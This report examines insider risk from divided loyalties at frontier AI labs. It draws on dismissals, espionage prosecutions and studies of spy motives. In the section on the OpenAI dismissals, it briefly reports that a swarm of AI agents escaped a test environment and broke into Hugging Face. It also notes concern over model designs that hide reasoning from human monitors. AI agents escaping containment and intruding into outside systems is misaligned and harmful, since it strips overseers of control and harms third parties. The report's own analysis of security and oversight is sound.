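# Insider risk from divided loyalties at frontier AI labs

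## What are labs protecting, and what is a divided loyalty?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access in a way that harms it, deliberately or not. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its insiders include researchers, engineers, managers and contractors. Many of them are also loyal to someone or something outside the company, such as a partner, an old team, a scientific field, a political cause, an investor or a country. A divided loyalty is an outside loyalty that can conflict with the duty to keep the employer's secrets. People can act on a divided loyalty without wishing their employer harm.

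Two older traditions offer protection. Governments did most to develop the insider-threat program, an organised effort to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders through vetting, limits on access, monitoring and reporting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its guide to such programs in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide recommends a joint group from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy, so that the same people see scattered signs of trouble. Banks developed the information barrier, or Chinese wall, which uses rules, separation and surveillance to keep confidential information in one part of a firm from reaching another. The barrier lets a bank advise on a secret merger while its traders deal in shares of the companies involved.

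How much either one can help an AI lab depends on what the lab has to protect and who is likely to give it away.

### A file and a sentence

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and the file that holds them is called the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less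 than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

A lab that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) deals with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. It says that these developers can no longer observe or trace how people use the model, and that malicious actors can strip out its safety features with further training. The same would be true of a stolen copy, and no one could recall it. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. Running and retraining the largest models takes expertise, however, so the framework expects well-resourced actors to pose most of this particular risk.

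A capability finding is knowledge of what a model can do, such as a test result or an evaluator's judgment after a week with the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Until a developer announces such a conclusion, only its staff and the people they have told know it.

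Most such findings stay inside the labs, but a published one shows what they look like. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult problems relevant to biosecurity and up to 13 hours to work on them. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading language models of 2025. The main result fits in one sentence: AI help raised novices' accuracy on hard biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher with the models, and on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the assisted novices beat the experts. The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how much the models would help at a laboratory bench.

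That line has 70 characters and takes up 70 bytes. Now take a model with a trillion parameters and store each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

The file is about 14 billion times the size of the sentence. This assumes one byte per parameter, which gives the right order of magnitude, though developers can store the numbers more or less precisely. When the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that its 2.8 trillion parameters made a download of 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026)), a little over half a byte each. Transferring one terabyte at a gigabit per second takes more than two hours. RAND treats this bulk as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and to block. Nobody can memorize the weights, but anyone who has read the sentence above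 can remember it and take it out of the lab without transferring a file.

A finding does less on its own than a file does, because it cannot be run, and the harm depends on who hears it. Someone planning an attack learns which model to seek out and what to use it for. A rival lab or a foreign ministry learns that something is possible and therefore worth paying for. An investor learns of it before the rest of the market. Zhang and colleagues called their own result a potential "attention hazard", a danger that comes from pointing people towards something. They published it anyway, without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back safeguards and governance. A finding can deserve publication even if an insider should not pass it on privately, because publication also reaches the people who build defences, while a private tip reaches only those the insider favours.

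### What makes a secret easy to lose

Labs have a third kind of secret, and security researchers have studied how it escapes in some detail. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July, describe how exposed an insight is by four properties:

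- **Size.** How much is there to convey? A tuning trick may take a few sentences, a complete training pipeline tens of thousands of lines of code. Small things are harder to secure.
- **Access.** How many people need it for their work? Each of them is another way out.
- **Medium.** Where does it live: in code, in a design document, on a slide for the executives, in somebody's memory?
- **Observability.** Can outsiders work it out from the behaviour of the finished product?

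Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how important a technical insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers add that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

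RAND's analysis is about techniques. It leaves weights out of its definition and does not treat test results as a separate asset, so applying it to capability findings is an inference, based on the fact that techniques and findings can both be very small. Their small size makes findings among the easiest assets to take. Many people probably need access to them too, since a worrying result concerns the testers, the people who build safeguards, the managers who decide on release and the lawyers who advise them. Findings are kept in dashboards, memos and people's memories. Outsiders cannot test a model they cannot reach, but anyone with an account can start trying on the day of release. Many findings therefore lose their value as secrets within months, whereas a training trick might keep its value for years.

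A listener can test a technique by trying it but can't test a finding about an unreleased model, so the finding's value depends on who reports it. Coming from a stranger, it is a rumour, but coming from a friend on the testing team, it is close to fact. Personal ties therefore matter more for findings than the RAND framework would suggest, because they give the insider a reason to talk and the listener a reason to believe.

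### Three questions about an insider

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and former employees. CISA sorts insider threats by intent. Unintentional threats come from negligence, such as carelessly ignoring a known rule, or from accidents, such as mistyping an email address. Intentional threats are actions to harm the organisation "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". CISA notes that people often use "intentional insider" and "malicious insider" as synonyms.

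A researcher might deliberately tell a worried friend about a test result, wanting nothing for it and bearing the lab no grudge. CISA's list of harmful behaviour includes espionage and unauthorised disclosure, so a program that followed the list would cover her act, but the scheme has no category for her motive. INSA, an American association for the intelligence and national-security sector, classes any insider who causes harm without malicious intent as "unintentional", which puts her in the same category as the victims of phishing emails.

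The label matters because it affects which remedy is chosen. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research overview, divides non-malicious insiders into two groups. It suggests better training or procedures for those who make honest mistakes, and stronger engagement with work for those who take too little care. Neither remedy obviously fits the researcher, who may know the policy well and love her job.

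She differs from the others in whether she intends to harm her employer, whether she knows she is breaking a rule, and whom she means to benefit.

| Insider | Intends harm? | Knows it breaks a rule? | Means to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | No | Sometimes | Nobody in particular; at most saves themselves trouble |
| Malicious | Yes, or accepts it as the price of a gain | Yes | Themselves, or an outsider who pays or shares the grudge |
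| Divided | No | Usually, often with an excuse ready | A person, group, cause or country they care about |

Suppose an outsider learns that an unreleased model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. A negligent evaluator might have left the results open on a laptop on a train. A malicious one might have sold them after the lab passed him over for promotion. One with divided loyalties might have told a friend who works in hospital infection control, hoping that the hospital would prepare. The lab loses the same secret in each case, but a locked screen would have prevented the first leak and not the last.

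Real cases are less clear-cut. Knowledge of the rule is the least clear point for divided insiders, because people often talk about their work without thinking of it as disclosure. Someone who honestly does not see that a rule applies is close to negligent, but differs in wanting the listener to have the information. Intent to harm can also be unclear. An employee who leaks to force a lab to slow down intends some harm to the company, but may see the leak as loyalty to the public, or even to the company's founding purpose. Employer and employee can then disagree about which row of the table applies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), in October 2026 OpenAI defended firing the three researchers as a response to a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

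### The ties that pull

Loyalties differ in whom they favour and in what the insider is likely to pass on. Every example in this table is invented.

| Tie | Invented example | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and partners | An evaluator's flatmate is about to put his savings into a start-up. She tells him that her lab's next model already does what the start-up sells. | A capability finding |
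| Former colleagues and future employers | An engineer helps an old teammate, now at a rival lab, past a problem that his own team solved in the spring. | An algorithmic insight |
| A professional community or cause | A virologist on a testing team warns two university colleagues about an unreleased model, because she thinks her field should have time to prepare. | A capability finding |
| Investors or clients | A manager lets an early backer, who stood by him when his last company failed, know before a funding round that a key test went badly. | A capability finding |
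| Country | A former army officer tells her old commander how well a model finds flaws in software, because she believes the ministry is unprepared. | A capability finding |

Weights do not appear in the last column, partly because a terabyte of data can't be let slip in conversation. Someone could still take them out of loyalty. An engineer who believes that powerful models belong to everyone might want to publish the weights, and someone with a strong attachment to a country might want that country's labs to have them. Either would have to plan the theft, which gives a lab more chances to notice than a remark between friends does.

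A person can also have more than one motive. The engineer who helps his old teammate may be hoping for a job on that team. The manager may owe his backer money as well as gratitude. Someone with a real grievance against a lab can find a cause that makes the grievance seem respectable, and may not know which came first. Any count of leaks "due to loyalty" depends on how the counter classifies such cases.

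Someone with bad intentions can exploit an innocent personal tie. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes insider recruitment and deceptive applications for remote jobs among the threats that AI labs face. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of human intelligence methods includes bribery, extortion, seduction, approaches to former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. Elicitation doesn't require a disloyal insider. It works on people who like to be helpful, and an existing friendship or a shared profession makes the conversation easy to start. Suppose an old classmate who reports to an intelligence service asks a researcher how the new model is doing. The researcher intends no harm, half knows that he shouldn't answer, and means to do a friend a favour. His intent, awareness and motive would be the same if the classmate were only curious.

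## Which outside loyalties have led to breaches or disputes at AI labs?

Real cases resemble the invented examples, but none is as clear-cut. In the most public one, at OpenAI in autumn 2026, the company had given the job of talking to outsiders to one of the people it later dismissed.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague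 Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR released its report in late August.

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, states that Astra's design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. In September its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. It asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

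Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in the chats with Greenblatt. This proves little either way, because many people use the setting for privacy, and it leaves both sides with less evidence of what the messages contained.

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. It has since been firm that there was a breach but vague about what it involved. In *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, Constantin (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the information had gone to an outside group that tests AI models, and that some of it concerned how OpenAI's systems are built. If so, at least part of it was an algorithmic insight.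 In *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, Riley (2026) quoted a slightly different statement, about policies on "accessing and handling" information. The word "accessing" may matter because Wang's case concerns an inbox.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they did not know who was. They argued that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their work to get several companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. They also wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders.

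Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He says he got nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they stood.

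Balesni's work required him to talk to other organisations. He was working on commitments between companies to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and see what it is doing. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

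Wang says she had permission to access an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. By her account, her mail program showed the two inboxes together, she opened a sensitive message by accident, and she reported it to the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, the incident resulted from leftover access and involved no outside loyalty.

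OpenAI rejected the group's version the next day. It wrote on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Forlini noted that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told. Either METR was one of several issues and Korbak heard about only that one, or someone's account is wrong.

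METR could say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the firings. Its role is also less clear than the first reports suggested. Bloomberg's source described a group that tests models, which fits METR, but later reports focused on Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood. OpenAI had let researchers from both organisations see internal records, so the information may have gone to people already cleared to see some of its secrets. The dispute may be about which secrets they could receive and through which channel.

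The central question is how clear the rules were. OpenAI's position depends on "clear policies", but the three say that the company changed its norms and then judged them by the new ones. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This suggests that OpenAI's rules about conversations with an investigator it has invited in needed work. It does not concede the case, because a company can lack a clear rule about such conversations and still have one about confidential documents.

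Much of the basic information was still missing at the end of October. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reported that the lawmakers asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a label with legal consequences. The three had also heard rumours of a further allegation, about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI never raised it with them and that they believe it is based on a mistake.

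If OpenAI's suspicion about the model designs is correct, the tie would be to a professional community and its cause, since OpenAI does not accuse any of the three in its published statements of taking money or wanting to hurt the company. Their careers show how closely connected that community is. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI systems. Before any of them took their latest jobs at OpenAI, they had started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry. When someone with such a career collaborates with an outsider, that person may well be a former co-author.

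### A document in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputes the charge and says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Most of the detail comes from him. The blogger thezvi repeated it in *OpenAI #8* with the caveat "at least according to Leopold".

In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Aschenbrenner described the document as a set of ideas about safety and security measures for future AI. He said that he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it out for comment, and that colleagues often did the same. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) by 2027 or 2028. He also connected his dismissal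 to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure. Far less is public about Izmailov. In reporting his dismissal, Riley does not say what he allegedly leaked or to whom.

Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 both say that they removed the sensitive parts before sharing. If so, each tried to protect secrets but relied on his own judgment of what counted as one, and his employer later disagreed. A researcher sees a line about the expected date of a technology as an opinion, while an executive sees it as a strategic plan. Even an honest judgment is weak protection, because people who want an outside colleague's advice have a reason to decide that the document is safe to send.

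### Old teammates and a new employer

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with several of her former colleagues. In January 2026 three of its leading researchers, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Murati announced that the start-up had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and within about an hour OpenAI announced that it had hired all three.

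Wired reported an allegation from one anonymous source close to Thinking Machines that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. Wired could not verify the allegation, and OpenAI, which has an interest in defending its hire, disputes it. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told her staff that Zoph had let Murati know he was thinking of leaving before she dismissed him, and that OpenAI did not share Thinking Machines' concerns about him.

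Rejoining former colleagues is lawful, and in California, where OpenAI and Thinking Machines are based, employers generally can't enforce agreements that forbid it. The researchers also keep whatever they remember from their work. No public evidence shows that any of the three used Thinking Machines' secrets at OpenAI. Such use would be hard to detect, because they had worked at OpenAI before the start-up existed and already shared much of the same know-how.

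### An alleged tie to a country

Twelve days after the dismissals, news broke of a much more conventional security case at OpenAI. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reported that the FBI had arrested an engineer at the company after it found a concealed recording device. Federal prosecutors allege that he planted it in a room where people discussed proprietary research, product plans and business opportunities. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) names him as Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors say he had communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, and agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. A jury has not heard the allegations.

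Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what information, if any, the device had collected. The motive is just as uncertain, because a message to a royal would fit patriotism, payment, pressure on relatives or something innocent, and a person's nationality does not settle which. If the prosecutors are right about the device, the case differs from a remark to a friend because whoever hides a recorder in a meeting room knows it is wrong and leaves an object the company can find.

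### Two cases about gain or a rival

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres. While employed there, he was also involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count. His defence had argued that the material could not be a trade secret because so many Google employees could open it.

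Ding had the most obvious financial motive of anyone here, but his case is not purely about money. The US Justice Department also presented evidence that he had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised in the application to help China reach an international level of computing power. A founder who wants state support has every reason to write this whether or not he means it. The economic espionage verdict establishes that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. It does not establish how he felt about that government, because the law does not require affection for it.

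In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A federal judge temporarily barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI, without deciding whether the claims were true. xAI then also sued OpenAI, which denied wanting any other lab's secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

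Ding's case and the suit against Li both involve files, and copying a file leaves a record of who copied it. The disputes about professional ties concern conversations and drafts.

### A public letter that broke no rule

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them, roughly a third of the signatories.

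Signing the letter was not a breach, because the signatories gave their names and an opinion in public and disclosed no secrets. OpenAI itself later backed a plan to slow work on its top models. The letter is still good evidence of a professional identity that crosses companies, since more than a thousand people from competing companies agreed on a demand that could cost their employers money.

Signing the letter is poor evidence of anything beyond holding the view it expressed. Someone who feels strongly enough to sign may be no more likely than a colleague to pass on a test result, and might be less likely, having found a legitimate way to be heard. Even if all three dismissed employees signed and OpenAI's accusations against them are entirely correct, they would be 3 of 394 signatories at the company, or under 1%. A security team that treated signing as a warning sign would investigate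 at least 391 other people for holding an opinion.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Tie | Asset | Channel | How it came to light | Outcome | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Safety researchers outside the company; none in Wang's own account | Allegedly details of model design; for Wang, an executive's email | Alleged private messages; leftover inbox access | Company inquiry after a press article | Dismissal | Whether anyone shared a secret, and whether the rules were clear |
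| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Outside researchers, in Aschenbrenner's account | A planning document, in Aschenbrenner's account | Sharing a draft for comment | Company inquiry | Dismissal | Whether the document was confidential; little is public on Izmailov |
| Zoph, Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Former colleagues and future employer | Unspecified confidential information | Unspecified | Anonymous source in the press | Return to OpenAI | Whether any disclosure took place |
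| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal | Conversations about research and business | Alleged recording device | The company found the device | Arrest | The allegations are untried; motive and any loss are unclear |
| Ding, Google, convicted 2026 | Own business, with possible state support | Chip and data-centre designs | Copying files | Company inquiry, then the FBI | Conviction on 14 counts | At trial, whether the files were trade secrets |
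| Li, xAI, sued 2025 | A rival employer | Allegedly files about Grok | Alleged copying of files | Company inquiry | Lawsuit and a temporary court order | xAI's claims are allegations |

In this table, a court has established a breach only in Ding's case. In the three cases where the tie is to colleagues or a profession, the employee or the new employer denies that a breach occurred. Those three cases are therefore much better evidence of how such disputes arise than of how secrets are lost.

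There is no well-documented public case in which a lab lost closely guarded model weights because an insider felt loyal to someone else. None of the six cases involves a lab's employee taking weights for any reason. Two older leaks come closer, but in both the company had already given the file to outsiders. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted them on a public forum. The person's identity and motive are not publicly known. In January 2024, weights from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the model as old and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Enthusiasm for open models could count as loyalty to a cause, but Mensch's adjective is the only evidence of that motive.

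That absence means less than it seems to. Suppose weights featured in a share *p* of all insider cases at AI labs. The chance that six cases picked at random would include none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself six times:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ = 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

Even if model weights were at stake in 39% of all cases, a random sample of six would include no such case about one time in twenty. Six cases without weights therefore can't rule out a share that high by the usual statistical standard.

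These six cases are not a random sample. Prosecutors prefer cases with copied files and access records, companies sue when a rival stands to gain, and dismissed employees who think they were wronged write public letters. A lab that catches a quiet leak can let the person resign and keep the matter out of the news. A researcher who tells a friend over dinner what the next model can do leaves no record, and neither of them has any reason to report it. No case in the table clearly concerns a capability finding, although findings are among the easiest secrets to pass on. Public cases can't show whether insiders rarely share such findings or share them without anyone else hearing of it.

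## How often does loyalty, rather than money or grievance, lie behind espionage and leaks?

The public cases from AI labs are too few to show how often loyalty causes a breach, but government records of spies go back much further. In a US Defense Department collection of cases since 1947, loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for about a quarter of American spies. Among those who began in 1990 or later, the share was just over a third, almost the same as the share for money.

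### The PERSEREC database

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed the 209 people in the database of the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest had avoided conviction, for example by defecting or dying, despite clear evidence against them. Coders used mainly published material, such as press reports and biographies, to choose one main motive for each person, and noted lesser motives where they found evidence. This table shows the main motives, grouped by when the spying began, with percentages calculated from Herbig's counts.

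| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 (9%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) | 9 (4%) |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

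Grievance, which Herbig calls disgruntlement, was the main motive less often than loyalty in every period. Money was most common as a motive in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Since 1990, money has been the main motive for one more person than loyalty has, so the order would reverse if one of the people classified under money had been classified under loyalty instead.

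Herbig's summary gives lower figures for the recent group, 22% for divided loyalties and 28% for money. These are shares of all the motives that the coders recorded, and one person can have several:

30 mentions of loyalty ÷ 134 motives = 22%

30 people with a loyalty motive ÷ 67 people = 45%

Loyalty played some part in 45% of the recent cases, and money in 55%. Two-thirds of the people involved had more than one motive. Of the 22 with a single motive, nine acted from loyalty and seven for money.

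Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. She also warns that spies tend to describe their motives favorably after an arrest, which probably makes loyalty look more common than it is, since devotion to a cause sounds better in court than greed. Spies who weren't paid did not necessarily act from loyalty. In the recent group, 68% received no payment, but across the whole database the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid spies before anyone could pay them. Only about a quarter of the unpaid spies acted from loyalty or ideology.

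### Where friends fit in

Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that an American puts before the United States. This definition leaves out most of the personal ties that matter in an AI lab. The coders classed spying to please a friend, lover or relative as ingratiation, a category that also includes spying to please the intelligence officer running the spy. Ingratiation was at least part of the motive for six people in the earliest group and 22 in the latest.

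Some of these people closely resemble the divided insider. Gary Maziarz wanted to help a Los Angeles County counter-terrorism group with its work, so he shared classified intelligence with members who were not cleared to see it. Others in the database thought that helping a second country would not hurt the first. Ben-Ami Kadish, who let an Israeli official photograph classified documents from a US Army research centre, told the judge he had meant to help Israel "without harming the United States".

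Of the 67 recent spies, 31 (46%) were motivated mainly by divided loyalties or ingratiation. That is a generous upper figure for loyalty as a main motive, because some people who try to please a handler are hoping for a reward.

### Has loyalty become more common?

The share of spies who acted mainly out of loyalty doubled between the 1980s and the recent group. Herbig suggests that travel and the internet have made foreign ties easier to maintain, and that more people with such ties now hold jobs with access to secrets. She also notes that PERSEREC had broadened its definition of espionage to include leaks, economic espionage, export control violations and secret work as a foreign agent. Classic espionage, passing national security secrets to a foreign government, fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78%. Some of the rise in loyalty cases may therefore reflect changes in whom prosecutors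 charged and whom PERSEREC counted. For instance, people convicted of secretly serving a foreign government are more likely than most to feel attached to it.

The previous edition of the study shows how much the result depends on the sample. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people and reported that divided loyalties were becoming a more common motive and money a less common one. According to The Washington Times (2008), 17 of the 37 spies since 1990 had acted solely or mainly from loyalty or ideology, and 10 for money. By 2017 the group had grown by 30 people, and the counts were 24 for loyalty or ideology and 25 for money. If the earlier cases were not recoded, seven of the 30 additions acted solely or mainly from loyalty or ideology and 15 for money. An older article by Taylor and Snow had described the opposite trend to Herbig's, with money and disgruntlement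 becoming more common motives and ideology less common.

The definition may also have changed. Washingtonian quoted the 2008 edition as including allegiance to another country "in addition to" allegiance to the United States, whereas the 2017 definition required putting the other country first. The rise from 18% to 36% is therefore weak evidence that spies' motives have changed. It is safer to conclude that loyalty has been the main motive of a substantial minority of known spies in every period.

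Of the 30 recent spies in the database with a loyalty motive, 17 were naturalised citizens and 13 were born in the United States. These figures cover only people who spied, so they don't show that foreign-born staff are dangerous. A lab that used them to judge its foreign-born employees would be unfair to the many who will never spy.

### Leaks to the public

Only seven of the 209 count as leakers, meaning people who gave secrets to the press, activists or lobbyists. Several said they were acting on principle. Shamai Leibowitz, a contract linguist for the FBI, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretapped conversations at the Israeli embassy in 2009. He feared that Israel would attack Iran, and he later blamed his "idealism and misguided patriotism". Herbig's definition fits him badly, because he thought he was serving the American people. An AI researcher who leaks a test result to warn the public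 would be just as hard to classify.

Seven people are too few to establish how often leakers act from loyalty, especially since so few leaks reach a court. Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009 officials referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects. None was indicted.

### Employees who took their work with them

Most spies in PERSEREC's database dealt in government secrets, so studies of company employees are a closer match for an AI lab. The CERT Program at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider crime since 2001. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 cases, all prosecuted in US courts, in which insiders stole confidential information from American organisations.

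The researchers found two overlapping patterns. In 27 cases, an "entitled independent" acted mostly alone, typically before moving to a new job or starting a business. In the other 21, an "ambitious leader" recruited insiders for a larger plan, such as building a competing product.

In 56% of all cases, the insider stole information within a month of resigning. Roughly a third of the independents used what they took to get a new job or help a new employer, and 38% of the leader cases involved working with a competitor for a new employer's benefit. Together, these were about 17 of the 48 cases, or 35%. Another 37% of the independents took the material in case they ever needed it.

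Many of these people had some claim to what they took. In 79% of cases the insider took material from their own area of work, and in 48% they had helped to develop it. Moore and colleagues think this sense of ownership explains why fewer than a quarter of the independents tried to deceive their employers, although 41% had signed agreements about who owned the work. They admit that they could not measure entitlement properly without interviews. If they are right, a departing AI researcher may regard a training technique as part of his own experience, and a reminder that theft is wrong would not deter him because he does not think he is stealing.

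The researchers found signs of job dissatisfaction in just 23% of the cases overall, including 33% of the independents and 10% of the leader cases. A lab that watched only its unhappy employees would have missed about three-quarters of these cases, unless dissatisfaction went unrecorded in the files.

Loyalty is harder to identify in the CERT data because the researchers recorded who stood to benefit more reliably than they recorded the insider's motive. In 12 of the 48 cases (25%), the insider meant to help a foreign government or company. Moore and colleagues write that loyalty to a native country "trumped" loyalty to the employer in these cases. But an insider may help a foreign company for money rather than out of loyalty, and Linwei Ding's case at Google showed how easily business ambition and service to a state can mix.

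### Would the warning signs appear in a contented employee?

Insider-threat programs often look for a sequence of warning signs. Shaw and Sellers described an influential version in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). An employee brings certain predispositions to the job, stress makes them worse, and the employee starts behaving in ways that worry other people. The organisation ignores the problem or handles it badly, and the employee commits a hostile act. Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as these factors accumulate, that very few employees show all of them, and that good management can stop the progression.

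They also state flatly that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." That is a poor fit for the evaluator who likes her job and tells a friend about a test result. Her act is not hostile in intent, and most of the steps could be missing:

| Step | What Shaw and Sellers include | A contented employee with a second loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Psychiatric illness, alcohol problems, poor social skills, past rule-breaking, contact with adversaries or competitors, unusual travel | Mostly absent, though contacts and travel may be present |
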